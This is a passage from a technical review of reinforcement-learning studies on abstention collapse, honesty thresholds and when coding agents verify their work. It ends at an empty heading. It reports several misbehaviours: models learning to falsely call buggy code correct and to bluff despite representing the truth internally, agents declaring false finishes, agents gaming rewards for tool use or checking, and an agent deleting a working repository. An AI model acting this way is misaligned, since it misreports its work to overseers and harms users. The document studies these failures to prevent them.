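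Suppose a group of 64 attempts all end in either success or the fallback, which earns a reward of 0.4. If the number of successes falls from 32 to 1, the total push towards success becomes about 16 times weaker when training simply compares each reward with the group average. Under GracefulRL, it becomes about twice as strong, ignoring a small smoothing term. GracefulRL can't create this push if no attempt succeeds.

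### What happened in the maze

Arora and colleagues first trained a small navigation network, which is not a language model. It could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take an open passage to a safe square, which counted as the fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of time was an error. They varied the fallback reward under RLOO, a policy-gradient method that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation:

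| Fallback reward | Equivalent penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | The agent stops using the safe square and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | It reaches the goal in some attempts but soon stops improving |
| 0.3 and above | 0.43 and above | It always goes to the safe square |

At the start of training, the agent reached the goal about 20% of the time. With a fallback reward of 0.3, it could immediately get more reward by going to the safe square. Every maze was solvable and practice would have raised the agent's success rate, but it stopped trying before it could improve. With a fallback reward of 0.4, GRPO failed in the same way, and a bonus for varied behavior did not prevent the failure in either method.

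GracefulRL learned useful behavior over a much wider range of rewards, but it still needed enough attempts per group. At a fallback reward of 0.8, it also collapsed with groups of 16 or 32 attempts, but with 64 it kept reaching the goal some of the time.

### Mathematics and Minesweeper

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at five fallback rewards from 0 to 0.8. Each prompt included an instruction matched to the reward, ranging from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult American school competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% under the boldest instruction to 8.9% under the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This model adjusted far more than the one that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on stated penalties, but the two studies used different training objectives and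 prompt wording, and either could explain the gap.

Even the cautious setting answered too often under Chow's rule. In the boldest setting, 79.1% of answers were wrong, so at most 20.9% were correct. This leaves at most 17.8% correct in the cautious setting, where answers were therefore right at most two thirds of the time, below the rule's 80% threshold. The cautious setting averaged at most 0.76 under the stated reward, less than the 0.8 a model would have received by always abstaining.

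The objective explains some of this. Suppose a model would get a problem right with probability q < a and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The average reward is highest if the model never answers, but GracefulRL's objective is highest if it answers in a share (1 − a)/(1 − q) of its attempts. With a = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that share is a quarter. These extra answers give the model a chance to improve, but they also cause more errors than the stated reward justifies.

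Rewarding a fallback outcome made Qwen3-4B-Instruct safer and more successful at Minesweeper. The model uncovered squares on a grid with hidden mines, where each safe square shows how many mines are next to it. Hitting a mine counted as an error, and running out of turns without hitting one counted as the fallback.

| Training | Fallback reward | Success | Ran out of turns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
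| No fallback reward | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without a fallback reward, the model made most of its errors late in the game, when it had nothing to lose by guessing. Arora and colleagues suggest that careful play leads to boards that are easier to finish. Safe moves in Minesweeper also reveal information, so the improvement may not carry over to tasks where the only cautious option is to give up.

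### The collapse law

Developers often add a KL anchor to training, a term that penalizes a model for drifting from its original behavior. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this anchor may fail to pull a model back if it starts refusing everything.

Suppose a model answers with probability s and abstains otherwise. Training adjusts an internal score that determines s, and a small change in that score changes s by an amount proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. It multiplies the effects of both the reward and the anchor, so both shrink as s approaches zero.

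In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The model uses shared machinery to decide whether to answer, so what it learns from hard questions affects easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

Under their collapse law, the average reward then starts below zero and rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. For example, a model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time averages −2.85 at a penalty of 4.5. If it answers only a random tenth of the questions, the average rises to about −0.29. The average reward improves steadily even as the model moves towards answering nothing, so a developer also has to track how many questions it answers.

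Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. In all three runs, its median probability of answering a separate set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the model still got 94–97% of those questions right.

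In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and kept everything else the same. The probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. A single run with a larger, 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

Standard GRPO can cause the opposite error, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, GRPO reinforces a right answer as strongly as it discourages a wrong one. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, as if the penalty were 1. At a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when that chance exceeds about 82%, so training encourages some answers that the model should withhold. The distortion would not affect TruthRL,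 the ternary reward that Wei and colleagues used successfully, because its penalty was already 1.

The collapse law may also help explain the logic puzzle results. The model trained without a penalty reached 84% accuracy, which is just above the threshold for a penalty of 5 and below those for 10 and 20. Abstention spiked at a penalty of 10 and became the most common response at 20. This comparison is rough, because the model was less accurate early in training and the puzzle runs had no KL anchor. Models also don't always collapse when answering everything would lose points on average. The medical models trained at penalties of 2 and 5 met that condition and still answered some questions.

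Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Once the model is in use, the developer withholds answers that fall below a confidence threshold. In their experiments, the share of questions answered with confidence above the threshold rose during training.

Other results favour training abstention directly. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their MATH models with one trained on a calibration reward, whose answers they withheld when its confidence fell below the threshold. At a penalty of 10, both approaches gave about 3% wrong answers, but the model trained to abstain got 63% right, while the calibrated model got 43% right. Arora and colleagues also found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers than a confidence threshold did at the same error rate. Direct training therefore seems preferable when it doesn't collapse.

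### The inaction trap

A penalty can also make doing nothing the best policy, in which case better learning won't help. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study agents that have to follow rules while completing a task, such as verifying a precondition before acting. In one experiment, they penalized bad actions but gave no reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They report only the general pattern, because the results varied widely at larger scales.

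A penalty for false success claims would create the same problem if true claims earned no reward. A developer is unlikely to remove that reward deliberately, but the agent never earns it on tasks it never solves. Every attempt at such a task fails, so attempts differ only in whether they are penalised, and training teaches the agent not to claim success. That is correct for impossible tasks, but the collapse on easy factual questions suggests that the behaviour could spread to tasks the agent can complete.

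To avoid the trap, Li and Shi keep the reward for completing the task and penalise only specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. They also reward following the rule and start training with a few demonstrations of how to follow it.

On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, agents trained with a penalty for harmful actions took 0.66 of them per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for the outcome. They had not become passive, since they took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4. Success rates were about 10% and 12% respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. With so few successes, the experiment can't show how the penalty would affect a more capable agent.

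### Is the reward wrong, or has learning failed?

A model that always abstains may have found the best policy for its reward, or it may be stuck on a worse one. Scoring another policy under the same reward can help to tell these apart:

| Experiment | Always abstaining | Alternative policy | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, penalty of 20 | 0 | Model trained at a penalty of 10 | 0.56 |
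| Factual questions, penalty of 4.5 | 0 | Answer only the easy fifth | about 0.13 |
| Mathematics training problems, fallback reward of 0.4 | 0.4 | GracefulRL | 0.44 |
| Minesweeper, fallback reward of 0.5 | 0.5 | GracefulRL | 0.86 |
| Medical questions, penalty of 10 | 0 | Model trained at a penalty of 5 | −0.03 |
| AIME, fallback reward of 0.8 | 0.8 | GracefulRL | at most 0.76 |

On the puzzles, the factual questions and Minesweeper, the reward clearly favoured answering or playing on, but training got stuck on abstention. The same happened on the mathematics training problems, where the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with RLOO, learned to abstain every time. A developer in this position can keep the reward and change the training, for example by using larger groups or GracefulRL's objective.

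On the medical questions and AIME, always abstaining earns a higher average reward than answering. A model that chose more carefully which questions to answer might do better still, but training that simply restored the answers the model had stopped giving would lower the average reward. If the developer wants those answers, the penalty or fallback reward is too high for a model of that accuracy. The developer can lower it or make the answers more reliable, for example by letting the model check them.

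### What these models could do instead of checking

Most of these models could only answer or abstain. They couldn't choose to run a separate check that took extra effort, so the experiments test Chow's threshold but not the larger penalty that makes running tests worthwhile. A fall in errors from 15% to 2% doesn't show that a coding agent would run its tests under the same penalty, since it might just report more failures.

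The puzzle models often gave up when they could have kept reasoning, which was the closest they had to a check. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Only 14% came after the reasoning had reached a dead end. The model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on about 70% of its attempts at some puzzles that the unpenalized model solved every time. In one case it followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but stopped one step before the solution. Longer reasoning was also risky, because an answer that ran past the length limit received a larger penalty than a wrong one.

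Users can at least treat an abstention as a signal to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong or malformed answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The researchers decided to use the extra computing power, so the result doesn't show whether a model would choose to do so itself.

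The agents that Li and Shi trained could take a separate checking step, since one of their rules was to verify a precondition before acting. But the reward gave credit for that step directly, so the agents didn't have to learn that checking helps avoid a later penalty. With the penalty alone, without that credit and the demonstrations, the agents did not reliably learn both to follow the rules and to complete the task.

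## An experiment that pays for claims nobody can check

In the experiments so far, the grader knew the right answer. A coding agent's claim that it has finished a task is harder to grade, because one failing test can prove a program wrong but no number of passing tests can prove it right. A developer who rewards success will therefore sometimes reward a claim that nobody has verified. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what a model learns from such rewards.

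In the coding task, a model reads a short Python function and calls it either correct or buggy. If it says "correct", it receives a reward of b, whether or not that is true. If it says "buggy", it must also supply a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. A checker runs that input through the function and through a correct version of it. The model receives a reward of r if the function crashes, times out or returns a different result from the correct version, and nothing otherwise.

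When a function has a bug, the model is always rewarded for falsely calling it correct, but is rewarded for calling it buggy only if it can prove the bug exists. Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy. A low score alone doesn't show that the model knew about the bugs it didn't report.

### The threshold in a single group

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts the model's counterexample when the model calls a buggy function buggy. This p measures the model's skill at proving that the function is broken, whereas p in the earlier formulas was an agent's confidence that its finished work was right.

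Suppose that a GRPO group of n answers about a buggy function contains k bluffs and n − k attempts at a counterexample. A bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average, so the group's average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting that from each gives the expected advantages:

- bluff: (n − k)(b − pr)/n
- attempt: k(pr − b)/n

The mix of answers affects the size of these advantages but not their sign. If pr is larger than b, every mixed group favors the honest answer on average, and if it is smaller, every mixed group favors the bluff. Honesty should therefore survive when

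pr/b > 1.

One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coder, started with p = 0.735. Bluffing by calling a function correct earned 0.3, so an attempt earned more on average only if r exceeded 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. With r = 0.51, an attempt averages 0.375. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each attempt then has an expected advantage of about +0.037 and each bluff about −0.037. Training favors the bluff when r = 0.388, because an attempt then averages only 0.285.

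Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov trained without that step. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold on one of their tasks to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, though they didn't train a model that way. A developer who uses standard GRPO therefore can't assume the threshold is pr/b = 1.

### Seven conditions

The researchers also used two tasks without code. In the first, the model decides whether a statement follows from facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. Answering "derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and 0.6 without one, and answering "underivable" earns r if the checker accepts the refutation. The problems had proofs two or three levels deep. The researchers "sharpened" some models beforehand by rewarding only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p.

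The other task was grade-school mathematics, with the same rewards as the abstention experiments: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three makes "I don't know" the claim that is always rewarded, and the threshold becomes Chow's rule. Collapse then means that the model says "I don't know" even to problems it can solve.

The last two columns give the values of pr/b nearest the threshold at which every run with the checker collapsed or survived:

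| Task | Model | p before training | All runs collapsed | All runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | Original | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2 | Sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | Original | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | Sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code | 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

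Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training and fitted nothing to the results, and no run above 1 ended in collapse. The sharpened models offer a more direct test, because they change p while the rewards stay the same. With r at 1.39 times b, the original depth-3 model stayed honest in none of its three runs and the sharpened one in all three.

The threshold is less precise than it may appear in the table. Most of the entries in the last two columns come from a single run, and each code experiment ran only once. For code, the results show only that the threshold is between 0.95 and 2.

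### A checker against a lottery

In two of the conditions, honest attempts survived slightly below the predicted threshold, where bluffing earned more reward at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by two opposing effects of training. While bluffing earns more, training makes honest attempts rarer, but because the checker rewards only valid attempts, training also makes the model better at them, so p rises. Honesty recovers if pr overtakes b while attempts are still common, but not if the attempts die out first, because training then has none to reinforce.

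To test this, the experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the model's starting p. The average reward per attempt was the same as at the start under the checker, but a valid refutation was no more likely to be rewarded than an invalid one.

On the depth-2 problems at pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to 68–85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less. In the runs with the checker, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to lift the ratio above 1. By the end, these models' attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. Only about one of those points came from a change in which problems they attempted, so the models had not simply stopped attempting the hard ones.

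In the nine pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Of the runs with the checker, five survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. Above the threshold, the lottery runs stayed honest too. The average reward therefore seems to determine the outcome unless the model's skill changes.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) supplies some of the theory by modeling GRPO with an unreliable grader. It finds that training improves a model only if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. When the two rates are equal, as in the lottery, training produces no systematic improvement.

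A developer shouldn't rely on winning the race. At a ratio of 0.93, one run with the checker survived and another was undecided, and at 0.80 none survived. Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race and recorded the simulation's forecast for the depth-3 problems before those runs had finished. At a ratio of 0.92, the simulation predicted that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered in time, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

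### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The single-group calculation covers only buggy functions, but half of the training prompts contained correct ones. These are the coder's results at four reward values for a valid counterexample. Before training, it called 66% of buggy functions buggy and 80% of correct functions correct.

| r | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct functions called correct, step 100 |
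|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the honest answer has the higher average reward on buggy functions, but for the first 40 steps the run looks the same as the one that collapses. Phi-3.5-mini showed the same pattern at that ratio, falling from 65% to 7% and recovering to only 49% after 200 steps. A developer who stopped either run early would conclude that the reward for the honest answer was too low.

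The correct functions cause the dip. On those, "correct" is the right verdict and "buggy" earns nothing, so training quickly pushes the model towards "correct". The model uses much of the same machinery to judge both kinds of function, so the push carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b).

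Here p̃ is the success rate with more weight on the buggy functions that still draw both verdicts. W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model is across the correct and buggy functions, respectively. A function adds 0.25 to the total if the model is evenly split on it, and nothing if it always gets the same verdict. The loss from calling a correct function buggy is c, and s is the strength of the carry-over from correct functions to buggy ones.

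For the coder, c equals b, W_o/W_t is 1.04 and s is 0.89, which makes κ about 0.92. Since p̃ was 0.67 instead of 0.735, honesty rises from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1. As the model settles on the correct functions, W_o shrinks and the required pr/b falls back towards 1. In a run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 2.1, honesty therefore falls first and recovers later, provided that some honest attempts remain.

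Bottman and Oblomkov checked the explanation by training the coder at 1.25 on buggy functions alone. The dip disappeared, and after ten steps the coder called 92% of buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% in the mixed run. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy as well.

### The harm from paying too much

The carry-over works in both directions. If the reward for a proven bug is very high, the push towards "buggy" on the broken functions outweighs the push towards "correct" on the others. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate from the measured carry-over that this happens above a ratio of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models.

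They trained each model once on either side of it, at ratios of 2 and 3. After training at 2, both models called correct functions correct about as often as before. At 3, both called about half of the correct functions buggy by the end, and the coder had peaked at 87% earlier in the run. A false alarm never earned any reward in this task, so the models lost reward on every correct function they rejected.

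On code, the ratio at which honesty rises from the start (2.1) is almost the same as the ratio at which false alarms begin. The gap is much wider on Datalog, where the calculated ceiling is near 4 at depth 2, and even a ratio of 3 lowered accuracy on derivable statements by only a point or two. The difference comes from the rewards. On Datalog, a valid proof of a derivable statement earned 1, well above the 0.6 for an unproven claim, so the model had a strong reason to keep answering "derivable" when that was correct. The code task had no extra reward for proving a function correct.

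Models trained only on broken programs can also become more likely to change correct ones. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to repair broken programs and rewarded them only for passing unit tests. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, the 4B model left 31% of them unchanged before training and 19% afterwards. The largest model went from 31% to 27%. With an added reward for making only the edits a repair needed, the figures after training were 48% for the 4B model and 46% for the largest, even though training still included no correct programs.

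### Paying generously, then cutting

Once a model is good at proving its answers, a smaller reward can keep it honest. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for valid proof, measuring the success rate again, and then cutting the reward while keeping pr/b above 1 at the new rate. By then the model has also settled on the items where the unproven verdict is right, so the early dip should be smaller.

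They tested this on the depth-3 problems. The generous phase was the sharpening, 200 steps that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then trained at r = 1.39b, which makes the ratio pr/b 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the sharpened one.

| Training | Lowest honesty during 160 steps | Honesty at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Generous phase, then the cut | 67–80% | 78–82% |
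| Low payment from the start | 4–15% | 20–47% |

Each row covers three runs. The comparison somewhat favors the schedule, because the models trained on it had 200 extra steps of training, and all three runs started from the same sharpened model. Still, it shows that a reward can be too small to make a model honest but large enough to keep it honest.

At depth 2, a single run with 100 steps of generous rewards stayed 89–99% honest after the reward was cut. When a lottery replaced the checker in the generous phase, p did not improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. Rewarding the model generously without checking its proofs kept it honest for a while but did not prepare it for the lower reward.

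The researchers did not try the schedule on code. The coder's success rate rose from 0.735 to about 0.80 during training at a ratio of 2, so by their rule the reward could fall from 0.817 to just above 0.375. That is only slightly below the 0.41 the untrained coder needed, so the schedule's main benefit would be avoiding the dip.

### Collapsed models still represent the truth

A model that calls every statement derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable statements from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe to the depth-2 model before the reward training, and it separated the two kinds of statement with 99% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

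Given a random pair of statements, one derivable and one underivable, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. The collapsed models therefore still represented the distinction, even though their answers did not reflect it. Bluffing describes this better than ignorance does, although a probe can detect a distinction that the model doesn't use when it answers.

However, the probe's scores had shifted, so its original cutoff classed 55–98% of the underivable statements as derivable, just as the models did. A developer who relied on that cutoff to catch false claims would have missed most of them. The probe also worked worse on the depth-3 problems, and the researchers did not test a probe on code.

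### How much an unchecked "done" can earn

Suppose an agent's bug fix has failed. The agent can write "done", or it can report the failure with a test that demonstrates it. If such a test earns 0.8 and the agent succeeds in writing it half the time, the honest report averages 0.4. The unchecked "done" must then earn less than 0.4 on average, or training will favor it. If trying to write the test also lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, the limit falls to 0.35. The same comparison applies when the developer rewards proof of success. An unchecked claim must earn less on average than an attempt to verify it.

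Penalizing false success claims is one way to stay below the limit. If the grader catches half of them, a false claim earns 0.5 − 0.5λ on average, so the penalty λ must exceed 0.2 to bring that below 0.4. This is the earlier threshold for admitting a known failure, with pr replacing the admission credit. If an agent is bad at demonstrating its failures, the scheme needs a larger penalty, a larger reward for proof, or a credit for admissions without proof.

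Because of the early dip and the ceiling, a ratio just above 1 may be too low, and a very high ratio may be harmful. The Datalog results suggest that a developer can widen the safe range by also giving a larger reward for a "done" that comes with evidence.

The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to working agents. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, and the bugs were single artificial changes to short functions that somebody else had written. The code models also gave their verdict before writing the counterexample, so the experiment tests which verdict a model learns to report, but not whether it learns to put effort into checking first.

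Evidence from a larger model supports the general principle. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming contests and gave it tools to run its own tests. In one trial, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could get most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed at 56–58%.

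Deng and colleagues then gave a reward of only 0.05 for a correct rejection without evidence and up to 1 for one with a working counterexample. Under this reward, the share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 41% to 63%. Here the unchecked claim was that a program was wrong rather than correct, but the remedy was the same.

They also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever the model accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version because rejecting good programs is also a problem when the task is to choose the best of several solutions.

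## Experiments on when agents check their work and what checking costs

The earlier examples set the checking cost c at 0.05, with a success worth 1. Studies of real agents measure checking as a share of an agent's steps, tokens or dollars. To convert such a share into c, a developer must know what a run costs relative to the value of a success. If a run costs a tenth of what a success is worth and a fifth of that cost goes to checks, c is 0.02.

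### How much agents check

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) divides coding agents' runs on 500 problems into phases and attributes 17% of the rounds to testing and other validation. The share is higher in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes to big software systems, where verification took up 26% of uncached input tokens on average and 37% while agents were repairing their first attempt.

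Models differ widely in how often they check their work. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) records whether models ran the demo of a program they had just written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none. But an agent that writes few tests can still do well. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, which was 2.6 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 could still run the tests that each project already had.

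Agents sometimes skip checks even when they have time for them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes "false finishes", in which an agent completes most of a long task, judges itself done and stops with substantial time left. Another check would have taken no time from other work, so overconfidence is a likelier explanation than the time a check takes.

### What an extra check costs and gains

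Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents ran a recognizable check after only 6–14% of their editing turns, before editing again or stopping. They then compared 17 ways to make agents check more, using seven coding models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. These are the average changes in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to an ordinary run:

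| What the harness adds | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Rejecting the agent's first "done" | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

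Reminders made the bug-fixing runs cheaper, so encouraging checks can save money overall. Rejecting the first "done" is expensive because it sends the agent back to work whether or not anything is wrong. On Terminal-Bench it gained at most 6 points for at least 60% more money, which is worthwhile only if a run costs less than a tenth of the value of a success. The best form of review gained 9.5 points for at most 25% more money, which is worthwhile as long as a run costs less than about 38% of that value.

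The separate reviewer also caught errors that the agents' own tests missed. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the agent's tests passed. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL format leaves out. The agent then fixed the bug and passed the final grading.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved, so the gains they found come from agents fixing their work. They did not measure whether agents became more likely to report the failures that remained.

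### SWE-Verifier: checking a few steps

*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied a check made before the agent acts. A small model, trained from Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action that a coding agent proposes, such as an edit or a command. If the score is above a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The small model learned from 30,000 action labels by GPT-5.6, which had seen what each action did.

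A higher threshold makes the agent compare alternatives more often. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.48% of 202 tasks without comparing alternatives. It solved 72.28% when it compared them at 0.47% of steps, at 1.02 times the cost, and 67.16% when it compared them at every step.

The gain at 0.47% is probably too good to be true. Runs took about 58 steps, so the agent compared alternatives roughly once every four runs. The baseline also had a spread of 3.5 points, and the researchers used these same tasks to choose their thresholds. The results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are more reliable:

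| Where the agent compares alternatives | Who chooses | Steps compared | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 0% | 75.47% | 1.00× |
| Low-scoring steps | Small model, scores only | 0.45% | 76.93% | 1.05× |
| Low-scoring steps | Small model, writes criteria first | 3.43% | 77.20% | 1.09× |
| Every step | Untrained small model | 100% | 76.40% | 2.26× |
| Every step | The agent's own model | 100% | 75.27% | 3.35× |

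The gains from selective checking are small, about the size of the variation between runs. The difference in cost is much clearer, and it also appeared with a second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which improved from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude the small model, which has to score every proposed action.

### Why more checking can do worse

A comparison can replace a good action with a bad one, so it can do harm at routine steps even if it helps at doubtful ones. Suppose it corrects half of the bad actions but replaces 5% of the good ones with bad ones. At steps where 60% of the agent's actions are good, comparing raises the share to 77%. At steps where 95% are good, it lowers the share to about 93%. A test that sometimes fails correct code can do harm in the same way.

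Zou and colleagues suggest a reason for such mistakes. Their small model learned to rank actions that came from weak and strong models and differed clearly. In use, all the alternatives come from one agent and may differ only slightly, which makes them harder to rank.

Checking can also disrupt the work. In one variant, the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and to make them diverse. Its runs became shorter, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 75.5% to 69–70%. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a working repository to prepare for another test, then failed to restore it properly. A second agent left its test files on the branches it was supposed to deliver.

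The timing of a check may also matter. In single runs on the 500 tasks, the agent solved 76.6% when it compared alternatives only while wrapping up (4% of steps) and 75.0% when it compared them at every fifth step (21% of steps). This gap of eight tasks is weak evidence in favor of checking near the completion claim rather than at regular intervals.

### LocalAgent: a reward for checking when it helps

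In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide for itself when to check, which none of the studies above did. They used a different task, judging whether photographs show the same physical object. The model, based on Qwen3-VL-4B, can answer directly or send parts of the images to a checker that measures how closely they match.

The researchers ran the original model on each training example with and without the checker's results to find out when a check was useful. If the model was right without them, they labeled the example "no tool". If it was right only with them, they labeled it "use tool". They also relabeled some examples from both groups as uncertain. During training, calling the checker earned a bonus on "use tool" examples and a small penalty on "no tool" examples, and skipping it had the opposite effect.

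This bonus could teach the model to make well-timed calls and neglect the answer. The reward therefore limits the combined bonus for tool use and correct formatting to 0.06 when the answer is wrong. It also limits the combined penalty to 0.12, so a needless call can't matter more than the answer. Loosening these limits to 0.10 and 0.20 lowered average accuracy from 80.7% to 77.1%. Setting both to zero lowered it to 79.5%, so a little credit for a sensible check was useful even when the answer was wrong.

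The trained model called the checker on 12% of examples and was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a model trained without the checker. The model with the checker took 337 milliseconds per example, compared with 258 for answering directly and 610 for calling the checker every time. When the researchers left out the labels, the call rate rose to 31% and accuracy fell to 79.4%.

The model was only moderately good at choosing when to check. On questions about a single pair of images, it called the checker for 11% of the examples the original model got wrong and 7% of those the original model got right. A developer could label coding tasks in the same way, by running an agent with and without its tests, but the labels would go out of date as the agent improved.

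### How models game a reward for checking

Simple rewards for tool use can make a model search too much or too little. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a model that received a bonus for any tool call searched on almost every question. Cutting the reward by 10% whenever the model used a tool made it search too little. *SAAS* (2026) avoids the second problem by penalizing only unnecessary searches, and only when the final answer is correct.

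An agent can also repeat a check that provides no new information. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting code, which an agent can collect by running the same test command several times. The remedy is a separate penalty for repeated or empty commands, with no bonus for avoiding them because the agent could exploit that too.

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the penalty for an error depend on whether the model had checked. Their model judges whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. It can decide from screenshots or send a probe to inspect the live system, for example by opening a saved file. Without a probe, a correct verdict earns more and a wrong one loses more. This is the reverse of penalizing a model only for claims it knows are false, because here not checking increases the penalty for an error.

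After training, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time on average, up from 69.6%. GPT-5.4, given a few examples, reached 68.7% and used about twice as many probe tokens. The reward records only whether the judge used the probe at all, so a judge could in principle get the smaller penalty by running a pointless probe and then guessing.

### When a model grades its own work

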